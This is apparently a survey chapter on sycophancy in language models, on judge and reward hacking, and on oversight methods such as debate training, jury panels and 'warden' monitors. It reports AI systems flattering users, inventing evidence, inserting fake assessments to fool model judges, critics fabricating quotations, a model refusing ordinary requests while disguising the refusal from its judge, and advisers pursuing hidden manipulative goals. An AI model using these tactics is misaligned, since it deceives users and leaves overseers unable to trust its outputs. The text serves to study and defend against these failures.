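*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the founding study, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now long out of date. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user doubted an answer and asked if the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a user's hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy, by up to 27% for Llama 2.

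The researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic to find out whether human feedback encouraged sycophancy. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

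The researchers then collected 266 misconceptions and wrote questions as if from users who believed them. For each, they generated 4,096 sycophantic answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored this answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Much of the 95% therefore seems to come from the reward model scoring explained answers above unexplained ones.

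Five crowd-workers without internet access also compared each sycophantic answer with the explained correction. They tended to prefer the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users in the conversation, so the answers could not flatter them. Some who preferred the sycophantic answer may have shared the misconception, and others probably found the false argument convincing.

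Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that raters are more biased when they judge answers to their own questions, because an answer that agrees with the person asking then matches the rater's own beliefs. If they are right, developers could reduce sycophancy by having someone other than the asker rate the answers.

Training against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes both increased during reinforcement learning, though some sycophancy was present before it began. When the researchers instead used the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, the repetition of users' mistakes declined. The reward model chose less sycophantic answers when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversation it scored.

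### Newer measurements

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (October 2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from five families, taken at successive stages of training, to find where sycophancy enters. They found two kinds with different origins. One kind, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text but present in every version with later training. That later training begins with imitating example answers, so rewards based on human preferences may not be the only cause.

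When the user's objection named another answer, most of the models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. An overseer who tests a model by challenging it therefore learns little from seeing it back down. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says of human oversight in general that a model that has found its error looks the same from outside as one that is giving in. If the overseer's objection was wrong, the model has agreed to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

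### People who got worse at judging

Sycophancy is fairly easy to recognise if the overseer knows the right answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary training also makes wrong answers harder for people to catch.

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a small Llama 2 model answered two-choice questions about long passages from QuALITY and argued for its choice. They trained it with one of two reward models, one that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments and one that learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. In the second task, a small coding model wrote programs for problems that come with about 34 tests each. In a pilot study, people had checked such programs with two or three simple tests, so the training reward required a program to pass only the two easiest.

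The researchers then had people judge the model's answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training. For the reading task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage and three minutes. Ten students with programming experience judged the code. They had ten minutes and could run the programs on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer.

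| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved, yet people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers. With the first reward, judges who had the passage did worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests.

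Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the judge cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained coding model wrote programs that were hard to follow, so judges relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. Such detectors work almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but this one did little better than chance on these models.

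### A dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training was very unusual. In the reading task, the reward models never saw the passage, and the model being trained saw only the beginning, which wasn't enough to work out the answer in 86–88% of cases. As a result, it could only learn to sound right. Many of the programming problems were also cut short.

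They reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward, using a newer Llama model and giving it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the study with human judges.

Wen and colleagues stand by their conclusion. In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, they argue that withholding the passage was realistic because people with limited time can't check long articles either. They add that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts.

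As the critique convincingly argues, the experiment is poor evidence that standard training on checkable tasks makes models misleading, and the one corrected run is evidence against it. But the human verdicts are still good evidence that people can miss a well-argued wrong answer even when they have the source. The two sets of results also fit the worked example. A reward model with no access to the passage has a C close to zero, so training can improve only the presentation. Once the reward model had access to the passage, being correct raised an answer's score again.

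Developers can fix a truncated passage more easily than a task that is too hard for anyone to check, and overseers of stronger systems may usually face tasks of the second kind. The programming result is also more credible than the reading result. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off text explained most of it.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product involved ratings from users rather than paid raters. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

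The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

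Before the release, the new model did well on automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Safety tests focused on malicious users. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the experts' impressions and released the model.

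A model trained partly to earn users' approval will tend to do well in a test of whether users approve, so the trial was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be. The experts' unease was the vaguest signal, but it was the only one that didn't depend on user approval or on tests built for other problems.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to:

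- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- let problems of behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, block a release even when user trials look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early.

An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight. This could help if users come to regret following flattering advice, but not if they never find out that the advice was bad.

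### What agreement does to the user

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how 11 models, including GPT-4o, respond to people who describe their own behaviour. On average, the models endorsed the behaviour 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, although users there had agreed that the poster was in the wrong.

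They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system that either took their side or didn't. When it took their side, people gave 25% higher ratings of how right they had been and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the system more, and were more willing to use it again.

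Telling people that a reply came from an AI system made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgment. The effect was stronger on people who saw the adviser as objective, and many described sycophantic systems as objective, fair or honest. An overseer could likewise mistake a system's agreement with their assessment for objectivity.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of agreement alone, because the other AI system disapproved of the user's actions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral system that gave several perspectives without taking sides. Over three weeks, 1,364 people discussed personal matters with one of three systems or with none. Users of the sycophantic system felt surer of their views than users of one that challenged them, but not measurably surer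 than users of the neutral one. They showed no loss of intellectual humility, but they became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three systems without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging system more often praised its advice as objective. So a developer who asks users which model they prefer may be measuring how understood the users feel.

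All this evidence concerns personal advice. A professional reviewing code has less reason to want agreement, though reviewers also have opinions and past decisions to protect. The experiments are more relevant to training, because ordinary users' ratings can become part of the reward, as they did for GPT-4o.

### Flattery and false argument

These studies show two different weaknesses in people's judgment. People like agreement and praise, so flattery works on them even when no fact is in dispute, as in the personal conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied. False arguments work for a different reason, which is that people can check only so much. The judges in Wen and colleagues' study had no opinion for the model to flatter, and they were paid to be right.

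People can often recognise flattery when asked about it. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticised researchers for measuring sycophancy without asking how people perceive it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and gave much higher ratings to those designed to be sycophantic. The same questions would reveal little about whether a program that passes all its reviewer's tests has faults the reviewer didn't think to test for.

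*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that read only the models' answers identified the kind just 57.8% of the time, but the models' internal activity separated the three perfectly. A correction that suppresses one kind of activity might therefore leave the others in place, and the answers alone might not reveal which ones remain.

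The most direct remedy for flattery is to subtract points for agreement. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making sycophancy worse. For the hard question above, it is 0.2 points, which holds the model's rate of agreeing with mistakes at 20% instead of 93%. Their penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so the developer must know which beliefs are false and be able to detect agreement reliably. A model might also learn to agree in ways the detector misses, for example by choosing which facts to mention.

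Suppose a developer removes the entire agreement bonus from that question. The correction would then lead by 0.3 points. But if the wrong answer comes with a polished argument that raters value at 0.4 points, the wrong answer leads by 0.1, and at β = 20 the model goes from giving it 20% of the time to 65% of the time. Having raters judge strangers' questions removes the temptation to reward agreement with themselves, but persuasive arguments can still mislead them. Sharma and colleagues' crowd-workers were judging strangers' questions, and false answers still convinced them some of the time.

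Better checking works against both when there are facts to check. If more time, better tools or access to the source raised C from 0.3 to 1.5, the correction would score 0.6 points higher, even with the agreement bonus and the polished argument left in. But checking does little for someone who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their brother, or whether their research plan is promising, because a rater has few facts to look up and a pleasant answer can keep its advantage.

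## Systems trained to win over a model judge

A model judge that supplies the training reward faces the same pressure as human raters. Training makes whatever the judge scores highly more common, so an error it rarely makes on ordinary answers can become its most common error. Most debate experiments don't test this, because their advocates weren't trained against the judge.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of wrong answers written in a certain style and 20% of other wrong answers. If 1% of the wrong answers in a fixed test set use that style, the judge accepts about 21% of the wrong answers in the set. If training then teaches a model to use the style every time, the same judge accepts 90% of its wrong answers.

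Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a judge can do well on tests and still be misled. They trained a judge to reproduce a stronger model's scores, and its agreement with that model reached 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Models trained to maximize this judge's scores soon got nearly full marks from it, while the stronger model scored them lower and lower. Giving the judge a list of marking criteria for each task raised agreement to 0.90 but didn't prevent this divergence.

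### Reward up, accuracy down

The telltale sign of judge hacking is that reward rises while accuracy falls. Researchers detect this using questions whose answers they know but don't use in training.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on school-level word problems. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer, and they didn't learn during training. The table shows how the smaller model, with half a billion parameters, did on 200 new problems before and after 150 steps of training.

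| Judge | Model's accuracy, before → after | Answers the judge accepts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

Even the best of these judges missed simple errors. It accepted a solution that was correct until the last step, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

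When Wang rewarded the models for correct answers instead, the larger one gained about five points, so the judges' rewards had prevented it from improving. The smaller one made no clear gain even then, so the judges' rewards explain why its accuracy fell in the table, but not why it failed to rise.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes hacking as worst when the judge is weaker than the model it grades. Wang tested whether hacking depends on this gap or only on the judge's quality. Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training were fooled less deeply by the end. In one comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled 3.5 times as soon. But 12 pairings of judge and model were too few to separate the two explanations. All but one of the judges were also at least as large as the model they graded, so the results provide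 little evidence about judges far weaker than the systems they oversee.

### Adding an opponent to the training

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most encouraging result for debate, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

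Each round of debate training worked as follows:

1. The model, acting as generator, reasons privately about a problem and writes a solution.
2. The same model, acting as critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. With six votes out of eight, the generator earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
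5. Training adjusts the model to earn more in both roles.

The researchers compared this with training in which the judge saw only the solution and training in which a program checked the final answer. In the first two conditions, they used the true answers only for measurement.

They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines four counts. TP is the number of right answers that the judge accepts and FN the number that it rejects. TN is the number of wrong answers that it rejects and FP the number that it accepts. Then

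MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has an MCC of 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of these and rejects 24 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 87% and its MCC is 0.69. If it later accepts 69 of the right answers but also 27 of the wrong ones, its accuracy is still 72%, because most answers are right, but its MCC drops to 0.20. The researchers counted a falling MCC as reward hacking.

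Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily while the reward kept rising, and the generator's accuracy on new problems peaked and then declined. With a critic, MCC held up much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% with true answers as the reward. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between relying on the judge alone and having the true answers:

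(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

The two-point gain is modest. The more important result is that accuracy stayed near its peak, because the researchers could find the peak only by looking at the true answers. A developer without those answers wouldn't know when to stop training and could easily continue after accuracy began to fall.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. Slower training would by itself delay hacking. But accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training and did not fall afterwards, which slow training alone doesn't easily explain.

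### What the generator learned

The generator trained without a critic learned to add text aimed at the judge, including remarks that posed as someone else's assessment of the solution. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The generator trained with a critic didn't show this behaviour late in training, but it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

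Skill at persuading the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. A model rewarded for correct answers earned much more on the problems it had trained on than on new ones, but the difference was much smaller for a model rewarded by the judge. The researchers' explanation is that a weakness in the judge is much the same whatever the question, while a mathematical method helps only with certain problems. This supports the sceptics' premise that an optimiser can find errors it can reuse, and it suggests that even a few hackable questions could affect behaviour on many others.

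The team tried other protections without an opponent. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. Having the generator write numbered steps, which should have made checking easier, led to a lower peak and a steeper decline.

In a further test, the researchers told the generator to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the generator ended up about as accurate as it would have been otherwise. This result is reassuring about rewards, but a deceptive habit the model has already learned might be much harder to train away than an instruction.

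### The critic can hack the judge too

Debate succeeded only when the length of the critic's output was limited. The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, penalising the critic for exceeding them, and all three gave similar results. In early experiments without a limit, critiques grew much longer, the judge favoured them for their length, and the critic won almost every debate. The generator's accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's blog post.

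Training fails if the critic always wins, because the judge then rejects right and wrong solutions alike. The generator learns from the difference between their rewards, which is then zero.

The limit didn't make the critic honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used capital letters and bold type to emphasize its objections. The team accepts some of this because a developer would use only the generator's first solution and discard the rest of the debate. The critic is meant to keep weak solutions from earning a high reward.

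A word limit can also keep a critic from fully explaining a flaw, a problem that may not show up in competition mathematics. A critic can often point to a wrong step in 100 words, but may need many more to explain why a research plan rests on a bad assumption. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players, and they want to find restrictions that give the critic more room to explain.

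### A weaker judge and an extra turn

The researchers also tested a weaker judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The generator hacked this judge sooner. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the generator answer the critic slowed it further. With both the critic and the generator's replies, the generator was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critic alone.

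The critic facing the weakened judge often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. When the generator could reply, its answers were also aggressive, but the judge's decisions again seemed to depend more on the mathematics.

The extra turn made no difference with the normal judge. Rebuttals had also added nothing in the untrained debates on code and puzzles, where the critics were honest, so there was little to rebut. A reply may be worth adding mainly when the critic has learned to lie and the judge is too weak to notice.

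The critic also struggled to persuade the judge of the truth. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained only the critic, using the true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

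### When accuracy rises but verdicts get worse

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026, with a more worrying result. Their generator became more accurate, and when the judge was weak, it did better with a critic than without one. But the critic learned to condemn correct and incorrect solutions alike in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones.

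These two results can coexist. Suppose 80% of solutions are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are then correct 86% of the time. If the critic's attacks cut those acceptance rates to 40% and 5%, the verdicts are correct only 51% of the time. The judge is still more likely to accept a right solution than a wrong one, so the generator still has a reason to be right. However, a developer who relied on the verdicts to decide which solutions to use would discard most of the right ones.

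Kenton and colleagues think their findings differ from those of Wells and colleagues largely because of the task. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, and the model they trained, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of them, so it had little left to learn. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is why its private reasoning was limited to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Part of the gain in accuracy may then have come from learning to cope with that limit. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a more capable model, which had to learn both to solve problems and to criticise solutions.

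The limit on critiques may matter as much as the task, because Kenton and colleagues' critic also took over when it could write freely. Wells and colleagues' main results come from a single run of each version, so chance could also explain some of the difference. Neither experiment varied the task, the models and the limits separately.

### Choosing the best answer instead of training

Training runs are expensive, so in 2026 Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research organisation, substituted a cheaper method, selecting the answers that the judge scored highest.

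For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, or more than 50,000 texts per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged them. The researchers could then make the selection of solutions, critiques or rebuttals stricter separately.

On programming problems, picking the solution the judge rated highest made accuracy worse. On ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles it raised accuracy by about 20 points, so optimising against a weak judge isn't always harmful. Adding a critic countered the judge hacking on programming problems and Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on the proofs. Letting the model think for longer instead of using debate worked less well than debate on programming and puzzles but better on the proofs.

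A follow-up analysis posted with the study found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped considerably, while selecting the harshest critiques made almost no difference. If that carried over to training, developers could skip training the critic and avoid the problems that training it causes.

Kenton and colleagues got a conflicting result in preliminary runs, where a critic that didn't learn worked no better than having no critic. They concluded that the generator and critic must train together. The disagreement may come from the difference between selection and training. Selection can choose only among answers that the model already writes, and it starts afresh on every question. Training can carry a successful trick from one question to the next, which gives the generator time to find a way around a critic that never changes. Gould and colleagues acknowledge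 this limitation, and also that their estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit from stronger critics.

### Whether tricks carry over to other judges

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates could make a judge more accurate. The judge answered QuALITY questions without access to the story. Training a small Llama model to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by four points, but training a consultant to persuade the same judge unopposed produced no such improvement.

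The debater learned to quote almost twice as much from the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. The researchers then showed the arguments to a second judge not used in training. Debaters that did well with the first judge also did well with the second (correlation 0.98). For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on the first judge specifically.

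Refuting the opponent seems to have contributed little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates, 75% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's case, and 68% after reading a single consultant. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from hearing both sides. Like other hidden-text experiments, the study provides little evidence about judges who can see everything but can't understand it.

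The study by Liu and colleagues shows that developers can't count on a different judge to catch the tricks a model learned from the judge it trained with. Besides the judge that scored answers immediately, the researchers trained judges to reason first, using the stronger model's reasoning as examples. Models trained with the reasoning judges also earned higher and higher scores from the stronger model, which looked like real progress.

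A Llama model trained this way learned to decline ordinary requests and surround the refusal with text that misled the judge into scoring it highly. It did this in all 100 examples the researchers inspected. Rewriting the stronger model's instructions to target the trick didn't help. GPT-4.1, which had taken no part in the training, preferred the Llama model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

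### Beyond questions with known answers

The tasks in that study, such as essays and advice, have no answer key and are closer to the work developers need model judges for. The debate training experiments all used questions with known answers. To extend debate training to other tasks, the Google DeepMind team suggests measuring success with a more powerful judge not used in training. But Liu and colleagues used a stronger judge this way, and it approved the hacked outputs. Only reading the outputs revealed the problem. Their study didn't include a critic, so nobody knows whether one would have exposed the hacking or learned to trick the judge too.

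The capability gap in the mathematics experiment was also small. The judge could solve 67% of the problems, and the generator trained with debate reached about 75%. A judge that close in ability to the generator can often check an answer by solving the problem itself. An overseer of a far stronger system would have to rely much more on the generator's and critic's outputs.

None of these experiments used human judges during training. Even one of Wang's small runs, which trained a half-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, took 9,600 verdicts in 150 steps. At three minutes each, a person would need 480 hours, or twelve working weeks, to give them. The Google DeepMind team expects people to design the rules of debate and audit the results instead of judging the answers. Some of the tricks that worked on these judges would probably fail on a person, since few people would mistake a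 solution's praise of itself for their own verdict. But a model trained against human judges would be rewarded for exploiting the errors that people do make, and the word limits that protect a model judge from a long-winded critic may not stop a short lie from convincing a person.

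## Panels, assistants and other protections for the judge, tested

Besides restricting the advocate with word limits, developers can try to protect the judge. They can add more judges, give the judge an assistant, discard verdicts the judge is unsure of, train the judge to handle persuasion, or ask for the verdict only after the consequences are known.

### What a majority vote does to persuasion

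If three judges are each right with probability p and err independently, their majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

At p = 0.6 this gives 64.8%. If an advocate's arguments reduce each judge's accuracy to 45%, the panel drops to 42.5%, which is worse than a single judge. A majority vote exaggerates whichever way the judges lean, so persuasion does more damage to larger panels:

| Judges | Accuracy before persuasion | Accuracy after persuasion | Loss |
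|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 45.0% | 15.0 points |
| 3 | 64.8% | 42.5% | 22.3 points |
| 7 | 71.0% | 39.2% | 31.8 points |

Most real panels fall somewhere between independent judges and judges with identical errors, who gain nothing from a vote. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, give a formula for this. For K judges who each err at rate ε, with an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance of the panel's error is

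ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

By this measure, K judges count as K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, three judges count as 1.5, seven count as 1.75, and no panel, however large, counts as more than two.

Laddha and colleagues tested 16 small models as judges of answers to mathematics, science and common-sense questions. The best, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. They then tested all ten possible three-judge juries drawn from the top five models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time. The gain of 0.06 percentage points, or about 39 of 64,824 verdicts, could easily be due to chance, and the jury cost three times as much to run.

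Three independent judges who were each right 89% of the time would have reached about 97%, so these judges must have made mostly the same mistakes. Two of the three were versions of Phi-4, which probably added to the overlap, and a few of the shared mistakes may be errors in the automatic answer key. A jury of models with different weaknesses might do better, but a developer would have to know which questions each model gets wrong to choose one.

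These judges could see a reference answer, and nobody was trying to persuade them. Persuasion could make their errors more alike. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a small Llama model to persuade another Llama model, and it also became more persuasive to models from Mistral and Qwen. So using judges from different companies doesn't guarantee that an argument that works on one will fail on the others.

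### Panels of people

Carro and colleagues tested panels in the project on unfamiliar science and technology. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and given their verdicts separately. In a plain majority vote, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. The researchers also tried weighting each vote by the voter's stated confidence, so that one person who was 90% confident would outvote two who were each 40% confident. With this weighting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result of any panel method they tried with people.

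Most of the 19-point gain comes from the debate, because the figures compare panels before and after it. Individual judges in the same experiments improved from 48% to 59%. If three independent judges were each right 59% of the time, their majority would be right 63% of the time, almost exactly what the plain vote achieved. The panel therefore seems to add about four points, and weighting by confidence about three more, but those three points are only two groups out of 72, too few to show that weighting helps.

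The panels also had trouble with shared misconceptions. In half the groups, most members started with a false general belief about the topic. These groups' confidence-weighted accuracy rose from 19% to 44% after a debate, so they were still wrong more often than right. Groups in which most members started with the true belief went from 72% to 86%.

### When the judges talk to each other

UK AISI lists as an open question whether raters should discuss their preferences before giving a rating. Carro and colleagues had 127 people read a debate, give a verdict, and then talk it over for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Another 105 people each discussed a debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

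Requiring panels of models to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Each panel had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers had given general beliefs about a topic. Two of the three copies held the true belief in half the panels and the false one in the other half. Most of the drop came from panels where the majority started with the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 82%.

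The copies tended to conform to the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% of judges in the minority changed their verdict, compared with 5% of those in the majority. When it didn't have to agree, 25% of minority judges and 8% of majority judges changed theirs. In three-judge panels that were free to disagree, minority judges with the true belief abandoned the right answer 26% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted it 18% of the time. The judges with the true belief gave in more often even though they had been more confident.

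Discussion did help mixed panels. With seven judges drawn from five models, each playing a different person, accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. With seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 51% to 48%, which may be chance. The mixed panels differed in both model and persona, so we can't tell which of the two helped. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in mixed panels, although voting was the safer method for identical ones. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven made no reliable difference to final accuracy under any method.

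A developer who wants a panel should therefore collect each member's verdict separately, before any discussion, and count those verdicts. Discussion may help if the members know different things, but it could also persuade a judge who resisted an argument the first time, because other members may repeat it.

### A second model that warns the judge

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", an assistant that reads the conversation between a person and an AI adviser but not the adviser's private reasoning. After each of the adviser's messages, the warden either stays silent or sends the person a short private note explaining what looks wrong and what to do about it. It can't block or change anything.

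In one experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI adviser, Gemini 3 Flash: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which business plan to present, and which folders to let a coding assistant access. The adviser had a hidden goal in two of the decisions, such as selling the fund with the highest broker's fee, and gave honest help in the other two. Some participants also had a warden, the weaker model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

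The manipulative adviser got its way 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Its success rate fell by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the business plan. For hiring it fell by only 19 points, which could be due to chance.

The warden also raised false alarms. When the adviser was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes flagged an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as steering. In the investment task, it sometimes flagged honest advice to choose the fund with the best expected return as manipulation. Some of the other "wrong" decisions were harmless, as when people sent the coding assistant the files it needed instead of opening the whole folder.

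Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful manipulation is. If a manipulated decision and a needlessly cautious one do equal harm, a warden with these success rates is worthwhile only when at least 20% of conversations are manipulative. If a manipulated decision is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. A warden therefore makes more sense for a decision about releasing a model than for every conversation with a shopping assistant.

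Wachowiak and colleagues also simulated 16,212 conversations in which models stood in for people, covering 14 kinds of decision. The manipulative adviser succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% with one, but the warden also lowered success with an honest adviser by 14.8 points. Even a warden no more capable than the model it protected cut the manipulative adviser's success rate to 13.5%, compared with 10.8% for a warden as capable as the adviser. This is encouraging for overseers of stronger systems, who may not have an equally strong model they trust.

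The content of the notes seems to matter. In a smaller set of simulations, manipulation succeeded 23 points less often when the warden explained its concern than when it could send only a fixed warning. Simply telling the target to be sceptical also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better. But the simulated targets followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so these results are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how much a warden would help a person. In the human experiment, some of the benefit may have come just from participants knowing that a warden was there.

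### Who oversees the warden?

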